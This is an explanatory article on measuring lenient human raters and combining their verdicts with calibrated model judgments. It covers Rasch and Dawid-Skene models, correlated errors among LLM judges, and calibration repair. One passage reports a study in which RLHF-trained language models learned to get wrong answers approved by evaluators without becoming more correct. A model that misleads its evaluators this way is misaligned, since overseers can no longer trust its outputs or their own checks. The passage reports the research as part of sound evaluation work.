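# Combining lenient human judgments with calibrated model judgments

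## What lenient raters and calibrated models are

Raters are people who judge items, such as teachers marking essays, triage nurses sorting patients by urgency, and data annotators deciding whether an AI system's answer is acceptable. Their mistakes often lean toward passing work that should fail or scoring it too high. A statistical or AI model can now judge many of the same items and attach a probability to each. Its scale may be more accurate than the rater's, but it uses different evidence and makes errors of its own. The best way to combine the two judgments depends on the kinds of errors in each.

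Suppose a rater checks 1,000 answers, of which 600 are good and 400 are bad by the reference standard. The reference standard is whatever serves as the truth in a given setting, such as an expert panel's verdict, an exam result, or what later happened to a patient. The rater passes 95% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones.

| | Rater passes | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 570 | 30 | 600 |
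| Bad answers | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

The rater reports a pass rate of 73%. The true rate is 60%.

This rater is lenient. Leniency is a systematic tendency to judge items more favorably than the reference standard does, and severity is the opposite. In pass-or-fail work, a lenient rater has a higher error rate on bad answers than on good ones. This rater passes 40% of bad answers, which is the false-approval rate, and fails only 5% of good ones. The 13-point inflation results from those two rates and the mix of good and bad answers. If the same rater judged 950 good answers and 50 bad ones, about 92% would pass, which is below the true 95%, because the rater would wrongly fail about 48 good answers and wrongly pass only 20 bad ones. A pass rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a rater is lenient.

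Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, describes two standards for judging leniency, the scores of other raters and benchmark scores from experts, and the two can disagree. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, studied 15 people who had scored news summaries from 1 to 7. They used a statistical rater model, which estimates the quality of the items and the severity of the raters together. In its estimates, three raters were consistently lenient and three others mostly severe, relative to the rest. Yet most of the 15 rarely used the low scores and tended to give 7s. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say this might be because the summaries were very good or because the raters could not tell the levels apart. Comparing the 15 raters with each other cannot show which explanation is right. Leniency common to every rater in a pool is called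 shared leniency, and it can be detected only by comparison with an outside standard.

### Noise, caution and differences of standard

Noise is error without a consistent direction. Averaging cancels it, but does not cancel bias such as leniency. A second rater who wrongly rejected 95 good answers and wrongly passed 95 bad ones would make 190 mistakes, as many as the lenient rater, but would still report the correct pass rate of 60%.

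Some raters avoid the ends of a scale, which is called central tendency. A rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale scores weak work too high and strong work too low, but may still get the average right. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) therefore treats harshness and leniency as one continuum, accuracy and randomness as another, and centrality and extremism as a third. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites studies in which large language models used as evaluators also bunched their scores toward the middle.

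Raters may also look lenient because they are applying a different but reasonable standard. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared human annotators with an LLM judge, a large language model that scores outputs, on answers to questions about statutes. The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. In 10.8% of cases only the humans accepted the answer, and in 0.9% only the judge did. The judge rejected some answers that were factually consistent but underspecified, and whether those should pass depends on the standard. The humans could see the official answers, and *Beyond Case Law* describes the judge as the stringent party.

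*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) contains a clearer example. Its LLM judge was asked to catch any factual error, while the dataset's labels recorded only whether an answer repeated one planted falsehood. Human reviewers checked 25 of the answers that the judge had flagged and the labels treated as clean. They found no genuine false alarms: 22 answers contained some other error, 2 had wrong labels, and 1 was unclear. The raw disagreement between judge and labels therefore reflected their different tasks and would have been a misleading measure of leniency or severity.

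### Why raters lean toward approval

Kindness is the most familiar cause of leniency. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studied the Regents exams, which New York students must pass to graduate from high school. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers at the students' own schools graded the exams and inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff, or about 6% of all tests. The inflation disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading. School accountability rules and performance pay did not explain the inflation, and Dee and colleagues attributed it largely to altruism.

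The Regents case also shows uneven leniency, which varies with the item, the person judged or the rater's circumstances. Subtracting a few points from every score would have penalized the large majority whose scores nobody had changed. Peer ratings can be similarly uneven. In an experiment summarized by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010), students told to keep the peace inflated the scores of the low and medium performers in their project groups.

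Incentives can produce leniency among strangers. In *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2022), 780 online workers typed out hard-to-read text, and other people rated them after seeing one page of work out of ten. True performance averaged about 42.5%. The mean rating was 43.2% when nothing depended on it, 51.5% when it set the worker's bonus, and 46.7% when raters also earned money for accuracy. Raters who scored as more prosocial on a separate test were not systematically more lenient, and they spent longer on the task.

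A rater may also give the benefit of the doubt. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, model a manager who wants to be accurate but minds underrating an employee more than overrating one. If underrating feels six times as bad, the best rating is the one that the employee's true competence has a one-in-seven chance of exceeding. In their worked example, competence averages 50, and the manager sees noisy performances of 40 and 60 from two employees. Allowing for the noise, the best estimates of their competence are 43.6 and 56.4. The manager adds 5.1 points to each and awards about 48.7 and 61.5. The weaker employee's rating is therefore about 8.7 points above the observed performance, and the stronger employee's is about 1.5 points above.

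In this model, managers inflate ratings because they are uncertain, and a manager who knew the truth would report it. The evidence for this is mixed. When Kusterer and Sliwka let raters see four pages instead of one, with the bonus still at stake, the mean rating fell only from 51.5% to 50.4%.

Finally, raters miss flaws. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The raters approved 41.0% and 46.7% of the wrong answers in two versions of the question-answering task, and 29.6% of the wrong programs. The 40% in the running example is ordinary for raters in a hurry.

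Not all of this was leniency. In the first question-answering version, the evaluators misjudged 42.9% of outputs overall, so they also rejected some correct ones. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly on a proxy for human approval. Correctness barely improved, but the three false-approval rates rose to 65.1%, 70.2% and 47.9%. Raters may miss errors partly because they rely on surface features. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations.

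### More raters of the same kind

The usual remedy for unreliable judgment is more of it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show why this can fail. They write each score as the sum of true quality *θ*, a constant *γ* that belongs to the rater, and noise with variance *σ²*. If one rater scores *n* items, the average is

average score = *θ* + *γ* + average noise, where the average noise has variance *σ²*/*n*.

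Adding items reduces the noise but does not change *γ*. Each rater's *γ* is the pool's average, which is the shared leniency, plus a personal deviation. Adding raters makes the deviations cancel out but does not remove the shared leniency.

Raters can differ widely. Zhang and Esposito found that two reviewers of the same batches of AI-run job interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. This overlap allowed the researchers to correct for the difference. But they put every score on the scale of the reviewer who had worked throughout, so if that reviewer was lenient, the corrected scores are too.

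In the running example, 1,000 answers give a pass rate of 73%, with a margin of sampling error of about 3 percentage points. With 100,000 answers, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 points, but the pass rate stays around 73%. Averaging the pass rates of fifty such raters also gives 73%.

Majority voting is a partial exception. If each rater had an independent 40% chance of passing any given bad answer, a majority of five would pass 32% of the bad answers and a majority of twenty-five about 15%. If instead the 40% consists of 160 answers whose flaws nobody in the pool notices, a panel of any size passes the same 160. Real pools are presumably somewhere between these two cases. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised the error rates of 71% to 90% of their evaluators, depending on the task, so most evaluators shared the weakness. Agreement among raters is not strong evidence that they are right,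 because, as Eckes points out, high agreement can coexist with low accuracy.

### What calibration promises

A model can help if its errors differ from those of the lenient raters. People usually want the model to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the items it puts at 70% turn out positive. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which the probabilities for a chosen set of events must add up to the number that occur. Under either definition, a calibrated model can be right about how many events happen without identifying which ones.

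A calibrated model can still be nearly useless. A model that gives every answer in the running example a 60% chance of being good is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 60% of the answers are good, but it cannot tell any answer from any other. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) makes the same point with two calibrated weather forecasters, one who always announces a 50% chance of rain and one who says 0% or 100% and is always right. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) found that, in real data on Italian football, forecasting the base rate for every match was nearly perfectly calibrated but gave almost no information about individual matches.

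The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), captures both properties. *Calibeating* (2022) explains that it splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. Refinement is the error that remains after replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed among the cases given that probability. Lower is better for both parts. The table applies the split to the base-rate model, a more discriminating model, and the lenient rater, whose passes count as 100% and rejections as 0%.

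| Judge | Stated probability that an answer is good | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate model | 60% for all 1,000 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Discriminating model | 90% for 500, 30% for 500 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Lenient rater | 100% for 730, 0% for 270 | 0.038 | 0.152 | 0.190 |

### Why the human judgment is worth keeping

The rater is the only one of the three who is miscalibrated, but still comfortably beats the base-rate model. Miscalibration accounts for less than half of the rater's error, and it is easy to correct if someone knows the error rates. Reading a pass as 78% (570 of 730) and a rejection as 11% (30 of 270) reduces the calibration part of the error to zero. The corrected ratings are almost exactly as informative as the discriminating model.

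Two equally informative judges may also know different things. A teacher who has watched a pupil work for a year, or a nurse who can see that a patient looks gray, has information that another judge may lack. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, argue that people's estimates differ mainly because they use different information, and less because of random error around a common view. They tested this on forecasts of political events and on students' guesses at strangers' weights from photographs. In both cases, methods that assumed differing information combined the estimates better than methods that assumed measurement error. The students had all seen the same photographs, so even judges with identical evidence may use different parts of it.

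Those experiments pooled only human judgments. Finding out whether a particular rater has information that a particular model lacks requires data on both. If the model's judgment already reflects everything the rater noticed, the rater's verdict adds nothing, however accurate it is.

### One item or many

A school deciding whether a pupil passes needs the probability that the pupil's work is good, while a ministry reporting a national pass rate needs only the total. Authorities that replaced cancelled exams with teachers' grades in 2020 needed both the individual judgments and the total to be accurate.

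In estimating the share of good answers, each wrong rejection cancels a wrong pass, so the lenient rater's 190 mistakes leave a net error of 130 answers. All 190 mistakes count when the task is to judge individual answers. A judge can therefore be good at one task and bad at the other. The base-rate model gets the rate exactly right but can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. The lenient rater misses the rate by 13 points, but is 2.4 times as likely to pass a good answer as a bad one (the likelihood ratio), and 89% of the rater's rejections are correct.

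## Measuring how lenient raters are

The 40% false-approval rate in the running example came from a table that included the true answers. People who run rating projects usually have little besides the verdicts. Two statistical models can estimate leniency from verdicts alone. The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's leniency on a numerical scale, and the Dawid-Skene model estimates each rater's error rates on categories such as pass and fail. Both models compare raters with one another, so they can miss leniency that the whole pool shares.

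### The many-facet Rasch model

Average scores, like pass rates, are a poor guide to leniency when raters judge different items. Eckes's chapter in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) analyzes 18 trained raters who marked 307 essays for a German-language exam, on a scale coded from 2 to 5. Rater 14's marks averaged 3.45 and Rater 10's 3.48, but Rater 14 had received better essays. After adjustment for essay quality, their averages were 3.15 and 3.94, and Rater 14 ranked as the third harshest of the 18 and Rater 10 as the fifth most lenient.

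The adjustment comes from the many-facet Rasch model, of which Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, give an early account. It treats each score as the joint result of several influences, or facets. When a rater scores an item on some criterion, the model says that

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that the item receives score *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability that it receives the score just below. The left side is therefore the log-odds of the higher of two neighboring scores. Its unit is the logit, and at zero logits the two scores are equally likely. The terms on the right are:

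- *θ*, the quality of the item. Better items have better odds of the higher score.
- *δ*, the difficulty of the criterion. Raters may give high marks for coherence more readily than for coverage, for example.
- *ρ*, the severity of the rater. Lenient raters have negative values.
- *τ*ₖ, the threshold for score *k*, which is how hard it is to get from score *k* − 1 to score *k*. The step from 6 to 7 may be harder than the step from 3 to 4.

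Suppose an item has a quality of 1 logit, and the criterion difficulty and the threshold are both zero. A rater with a severity of 0.5 has log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% chance, of choosing the higher of the two scores. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has log-odds of 1.5, or an 82% chance.

In the simplest version of the model, all raters share the same thresholds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish gave each rater their own thresholds, which makes it possible to distinguish leniency from central tendency. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale has widely spaced thresholds, whether they are lenient or severe.

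A computer program then searches for the values that best explain all the scores together. The adjustments can be large enough to change decisions. Linacre and colleagues applied the model to a certification exam for laboratory technicians, in which 15 judges scored 287 candidates, with three judges sharing the work on each candidate. One candidate earned 25 points out of 45 and another earned 33. After adjustment for the severity of their judges, their results were nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.41 logits. A pass mark of 30 on the raw scores would have failed the first candidate and passed the second.

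Training does not reliably remove differences in severity between raters. The raters in the Council of Europe chapter had extensive training, but their severities still spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the spread in the candidates' proficiency.

### Why raters must overlap

If one rater averages 5 on one pile of essays and another averages 4 on a different pile, the gap could come from the raters or from the essays. The formula predicts the same ratings if the first rater's severity and the quality of every essay in that rater's pile both rise by one logit. Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, a page of documentation for Rasch software, describes pairs of judges who rate separate groups of scientists. A scientist called Betty gets the highest score, but we can't know whether she was the ablest or had the most lenient judges.

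Essays that both raters mark solve the problem. Both raters are scoring the same work, so a consistent difference between their scores must come from the raters. The overlap can also be indirect. If Rater A shares essays with Rater B, and Rater B shares others with Rater C, the model can compare A with C. In the German exam, two raters marked each essay, and one further rater marked two essays from the workload of each of the other 17. Those 34 extra markings connected all 18 raters. According to *Judging Plans and Facets*, estimates are most precise when every rater marks everything, but less overlap still works, with less precision.

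Without any overlap, analysts have to make an assumption instead. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* suggests assuming that the groups of examinees are equally able on average, if the organizers assigned them to judges at random. That is reasonable for large random groups but would be a bad assumption when teachers mark their own classes.

### Adjusting the scores of 19 summarizers

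Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish took their news summaries from a dataset OpenAI had collected to compare ways of summarizing. The 15 raters had scored summaries of 639 articles on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models trained in various ways, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

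Raters did not agree well on the 371 summaries that at least two of them had scored. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and this version penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. These figures somewhat understate how well the raters agreed, because kappa tends to be low when most scores bunch at one end of the scale. On factual accuracy, raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time.

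The three lenient raters were Raters 2, 6 and 8, and the three severe ones were Raters 4, 10 and 12. Rater 10 also stood out for keeping to the middle of the scale.

The adjustment changed the order of the systems. Among the trained models, T5, a large model that had learned from example summaries, had the highest raw average. A smaller model that had learned from summaries of the same kind of news article was second, and a model trained with human feedback was third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other system, including the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters, Rater 10 in particular, had marked down the leading human-feedback model.

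Rater severity may not account for the whole change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a lenient rater should have raised every system's average by a similar amount. Part of the reordering also appeared in a simpler model with no rater terms. The researchers could not estimate a single model covering all the systems, so they fitted a separate one for each. Each fit has its own zero point, and comparing systems across fits assumes that the zero points match. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept.

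### Estimating error rates without the answers

Many judgments use categories instead of a scale. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, where doctors can record a patient's answers differently and nobody knows the true response. Their model consists of the share of items in each true class and a confusion matrix for each rater. For pass-or-fail judgments, the matrix reduces to two numbers, the share of good answers the rater passes (say, 95%) and the share of bad answers the rater passes (say, 40%).

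The difficulty is circular. Anyone who knew the true classes could work out the confusion matrices by counting, and anyone who knew the matrices could work out the probable classes. Dawid and Skene start from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and alternate between two steps, which the documentation of Toloka's *DawidSkene* software sets out:

1. Estimate the items. Using the current confusion matrices and class shares, calculate the probability that each item belongs to each class.
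2. Estimate the raters. Using those probabilities as fractional counts, recalculate every confusion matrix and the class shares. An answer with an 89% chance of being bad counts as 0.89 of a bad answer and 0.11 of a good one.

The steps repeat until the numbers settle. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure".

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through the first step for a single item with three raters. We call the paper's two categories good and bad, and assume that 20% of items are good. Two raters say the item is good and the third says it is bad.

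| | If the item is good | If the item is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of such items | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that Rater 1 says "good" | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that Rater 2 says "good" | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that Rater 3 says "bad" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

The probability that the item is good is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%. The majority is probably wrong, because Raters 1 and 2 often call bad items good, good items are rare, and Rater 3 seldom rejects a good one. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that biased raters can still be very informative once the model accounts for their biases.

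Verdicts alone can reveal how lenient raters are, because they show how often the raters agree. If three raters each pass 95% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones in the running example, and make their mistakes independently, all three will pass 54% of the answers and all three will reject 8.6%. If each had instead passed a random 73% of the answers, those figures would be 39% and 2%. The extra unanimous verdicts show that there are two kinds of answers. Three raters produce eight possible patterns of verdicts, which gives seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns: the share of good answers and two rates for each rater. With enough answers, the model recovers the 60% share of good answers and each rater's pass rates of 95% and 40%.

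The Dawid-Skene model can detect that every rater in a pool is lenient, which the Rasch model cannot do, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that raters are right often enough to identify which class is which. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model fails if too many raters are systematically wrong. The second, more demanding assumption is conditional independence, which means that among answers with the same true class, one rater's mistakes don't help predict another's.

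### When every rater shares the leniency

In the Rasch model, the limit is a matter of arithmetic. Leniency is severity with the sign reversed, so the formula amounts to quality plus leniency, minus the difficulty and the threshold. Add a constant *c* to every rater's leniency and subtract it from every item's quality:

(*θ* − *c*) + (leniency + *c*) = *θ* + leniency

If every item's quality falls by 1 logit and every rater's leniency rises by 1 logit, every probability stays the same. For example, an item of quality 1 with a neutral rater and an item of quality 0 with a rater lenient by 1 logit both have a 73% chance of the higher score. Ratings alone therefore can't show whether the items are better or the raters are more lenient, however many ratings there are and however much the raters overlap.

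By convention, analysts set the raters' average severity to zero. Eckes does this in the Council of Europe chapter, and the severities of the 15 judges in the certification exam also average zero. A "lenient" rater in these results is therefore lenient relative to the pool. If the whole pool is too generous, the adjusted scores will be too high.

The average rater is not necessarily the best standard. Wu (2017) analyzed essays from 886 students marked by 20 raters. The rater who separated strong essays from weak ones most sharply was also the second most lenient. A program that retrained raters for straying from the average might have picked one of its best raters among the first.

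Agreement between raters is also an unreliable guide to how lenient they are. In the German exam, Raters 13 and 16 gave the same mark to 12 of the 20 essays they both marked, which made them one of the most consistent pairs, but they were also the two harshest of the 18 raters.

The Dawid-Skene model has a different weakness. It works when raters are equally lenient but fails when they make mistakes on the same answers. In the earlier case, nobody in the pool notices the flaws in 160 of the 400 bad answers. Suppose that raters treat those 160 exactly like good answers, passing 95% of them, and reject the other 240. The verdicts are then exactly what they would be if 760 answers were good and 240 were bad.

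| | Raters miss flaws independently | Raters miss the same flaws |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 60% | 60% |
| Dawid-Skene estimate | 60% | 76% |
| True false-approval rate | 40% | 38% |
| Dawid-Skene estimate | 40% | 0% |

The raters who share a blind spot look perfect on bad answers, because the model counts the answers they all wrongly pass as good.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a more general result. They study panels of language models, but the proof applies to any raters. Let *p* be the observed frequency of some pattern of verdicts and *s* the unknown share of good items. If errors can depend on each other in any way, then it is possible that good and bad items produce the pattern equally often, and

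*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *p* = *p*

holds for every *s* from 0 to 1. The verdicts rule out no share at all. Assuming that good items attract at least as many passes as bad ones does not help, because "at least as many" allows equality.

The raters in the table above catch 240 bad answers every time, but their verdicts fit a true share of 60% as well as one of 76%. This ambiguity therefore doesn't depend on assuming that raters respond identically to good and bad items, which someone could object is unrealistic for a trained pool.

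Real raters do share mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators marked names in text and tended to miss the same hard ones. For LLM judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem directly. They gave ten judges pairs of responses with known correct choices, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges. With *n* judges and an average correlation *r*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

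*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

which is about 3.5 for these ten. Better judges were not more independent. Three frontier models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independence would predict.

Treating such verdicts as independent leads to false confidence. With the running example's likelihood ratio of 2.4, counting five passes as independent evidence would raise the probability that an answer is good from 60% to 99%. If the raters share the blind spot described above, the correct figure is 79% (600 of 760), even after fifty passes. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a quality-control system that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when a bias persists from one check to the next.

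Knowing each rater's error rates does not prevent this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three LLM annotators, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. In that example, a method that assumes the annotators err independently picks the wrong label even when it starts from the correct error rates.

### Evidence from outside the pool

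The most direct remedy is to have experts judge a small sample of items to the reference standard. Comparing each rater's judgments with the experts' gives that rater's confusion matrix without assuming that raters err independently. It also shows which mistakes raters make together. The main problem is that estimates from a small sample are imprecise. A random sample of 100 answers from the running example would contain about 40 bad ones, and a false-approval rate of 40% measured on 40 answers has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

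Getting a single figure for the share of good answers from the pass rate requires exact error rates, but rough bounds on those rates still narrow the possible range. Suppose outside evidence guarantees only that raters pass at least 95% of good answers and reject at least 60% of bad ones. If they pass 73% of all answers, the formula of Chen and colleagues implies that between 55% and 77% of the answers are good.

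An expert sample can also set the zero point that the Rasch model lacks. The analyst adds the expert as another rater and fixes that rater's severity at zero, so all other severities are measured relative to the expert standard. An LLM judge can also be added as a rater, with its severity estimated. In the German exam, one rater linked the other 17 by marking two essays from each. If that rater had applied the reference standard, the same 34 essays could also have set the zero point.

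Adding expert labels to a Dawid-Skene model is less dependable than counting the raters' errors on the expert-labeled answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers have expert labels, the other 9,900 can still pull the model's estimate toward the mistaken 76%, but they don't affect the direct count.

The experts may be wrong too. Wu notes that they bring their own perspectives and often disagree, which makes the choice of experts partly arbitrary. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) show in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that, even where a true answer exists, no panel size guarantees that scoring a classifier against the panel gives the same result as scoring it against the truth.

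Ratings can be checked against later outcomes instead of other opinions. Resnick and colleagues give several examples: a biopsy, surgery or long-term follow-up can confirm or refute a radiologist's reading, events show whether a forecast was right, and an investigation can settle a suspicion of fraud. Such evidence can be slow and expensive to obtain, but it is often available for at least part of the data. That part may be unrepresentative. For example, a college learns how applicants perform there only if it admits them.

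Project managers can also create the evidence by seeding, which means mixing items with known answers into a rater's ordinary work. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes the practice in exam scoring. Experts score some responses in advance, raters score them without knowing which responses are seeded, and supervisors use the results to decide whether to retrain a rater, rescore the work or dismiss the rater.

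Items with known flaws are the best seeds for measuring leniency. All of these seeds are bad, so the share a rater passes is the false-approval rate. A hundred of them give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 15 for a random expert sample of the same size. However, planted flaws may differ from natural ones. A wrong date inserted into a good essay may be much easier to catch than a weak argument, which would make the measured rate too low.

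### Do raters average where they should check every part?

Some leniency comes from how raters combine what they notice. A summary usually counts as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that raters instead approve summaries that are mostly right. One false sentence is a third of a three-sentence summary but only a tenth of a ten-sentence one, so a rater who averages in this way would be more lenient toward long summaries, and no single severity figure would describe that rater.

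The diagnostic uses one human verdict per summary and an LLM judge's verdict on each sentence, scored 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. It takes the minimum of the sentence verdicts, which is 1 only if every sentence is supported (the strict rule), and their mean, which is the share of supported sentences. It then compares how strongly each correlates with the human verdicts. If the mean correlates at least as well as the minimum, the raters were not applying the strict rule.

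With a perfect judge, a strict rater's verdicts would match the minimum exactly, so the correlation between them would be 1. The correlation with the mean would be lower, but perhaps not by much. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 0.95 for three-sentence summaries in which each sentence has a 90% chance of being supported.

Since the gap can be so small, the judge's errors matter. They also hurt the minimum more than the mean, because a single false alarm turns a minimum of 1 into 0. If a judge errs on 10% of sentences, about a third of fully supported four-sentence summaries will contain at least one false alarm. A strict rater could then look like one who averages. The proof therefore assumes that

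- the judge's error rate per sentence is below a threshold, which depends on the dataset;
- its errors on different sentences are independent;
- it is as likely to reject a supported sentence as to accept an unsupported one.

The sentences themselves must also be independent of each other, with the same chance of being supported.

Zhang and colleagues tested five openly available models as judges on four datasets of summaries. They labeled 492 sentences by hand to check the judges' error rates, and every judge's error rate was below the threshold on every dataset. The most accurate judge erred on 10% to 14% of sentences. The highest error rate was 29%, on a dataset with a threshold of 32%. They also took up to 25 summaries per dataset that humans had approved but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence, and checked the sentences that all five had flagged.

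| Dataset | Judge error rate that the test tolerates | Judges for which the mean fit human verdicts better | Human-approved summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | below 17.5% | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | below 32.2% | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | any below 50% | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
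| HaluEval | any below 50% | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The evidence for averaging is good on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, where the results for all five judges agree in direction and the manual check mostly confirms them. It is weak on the other two datasets, but a weak result does not rule out averaging. In a simulation based on DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal even though 40% of the verdicts came from averaging. The diagnostic can detect that raters average, but it is a poor measure of how often they do.

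The assumptions about independence and symmetry are harder to defend than the error threshold. All the sentences in a summary concern the same document, so a judge that misreads the document may misjudge several of them. Zhang and colleagues allowed for correlation within summaries when they calculated margins of error. A judge that is too strict would raise extra false alarms, lower the minimum's correlation, and make careful raters look lenient. On DiverSumm, half of the sentences that all five judges had flagged turned out to be supported or unclear.

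Developers often rank automatic checkers by their agreement with human labels. If raters do average, this ranking becomes misleading, because a checker that also averages could outrank one that correctly follows the strict rule.

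## When a model's calibration can be trusted

A model can correct for raters' leniency only if its own scale is sound. Analysts can measure and repair a model's calibration only against a particular set of labels and for a particular population of items. If the labels come from lenient raters, a model can look perfectly calibrated and still be as lenient as the raters.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

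A single answer is either good or bad, so it can't show whether 70% was the right probability for it. Analysts instead sort items into bins by stated probability. In each bin, they compare the average stated probability with the share of items that are good. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the items:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of items in the bin) × |share that are good − average stated probability|

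The discriminating model in the running example gives 500 answers a 90% chance of being good and the other 500 a 30% chance, and both figures are correct. Suppose an overconfident version gives 97% and 20% instead. The gaps are 7 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 8.5 points.

The ECE is only an estimate. Hanada and Futami (2026) point out in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that opposite errors within a bin can cancel and hide miscalibration. Small samples inflate the ECE, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as errors. In a bin of 100 answers given at 70% confidence, accuracy will differ from 70% by almost 4 percentage points on average, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

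The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every stated probability by one number, the temperature. Analysts choose the temperature that makes the adjusted probabilities best fit a set of labeled items. A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities toward 50%. In the example, a temperature of 1.6 turns 97% into 90% and 20% into 30%. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that neural networks of the time were often overconfident. For one network that sorted images into 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a temperature of 1.75 gave near-perfect calibration for a model that checks answers against a reference answer.

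Temperature scaling leaves 50% at 50%, so it cannot fix a model whose probabilities are too high throughout. Isotonic regression can, because it maps the model's probabilities to new ones using a non-decreasing step function fitted to the labels. The extra flexibility does not always help, and isotonic regression left an ECE of 5.0% on the same image network.

Both repairs assume that future items resemble the labeled ones. Of the 500 answers that the discriminating model puts at 90%, 450 are good and 50 are bad. Suppose the model then judges a weaker batch, with 200 good answers in 1,000, and separates good from bad as reliably as before. It puts 150 good answers and 100 bad ones at 90%, so only 60% of the answers at that level are good. About 7% of the answers it puts at 30% are good. Differences between tasks may matter as much. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026),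 earlier studies of LLM judges' confidence had not tested whether a repair fitted on one task works on another.

### How a model inherits leniency

Suppose developers train a model to predict the verdicts of the rater in the running example, who passes 95% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If an answer has a probability *p* of being good, the rater can pass it in two ways. Either it is good and the rater recognizes this, or it is bad and the rater misses the flaw. A perfectly fitted model therefore reports

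*q* = 0.95*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) = 0.40 + 0.55*p*

which is a special case of a formula that Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove for error rates that may vary from item to item.

| True probability that the answer is good | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model reports | 40% | 45.5% | 56.5% | 73% | 89.5% | 95% |

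The inflation is largest for the worst answers. It disappears at about 89%, and above that the model reports slightly too little.

More verdicts from the same rater would not reveal the problem. If the new model has the same information as the discriminating model, it assigns 89.5% to 500 answers and 56.5% to the other 500, and the rater passes exactly those percentages of the two groups. The new model's ECE is therefore zero against the rater's verdicts but 13.5 points against the truth.

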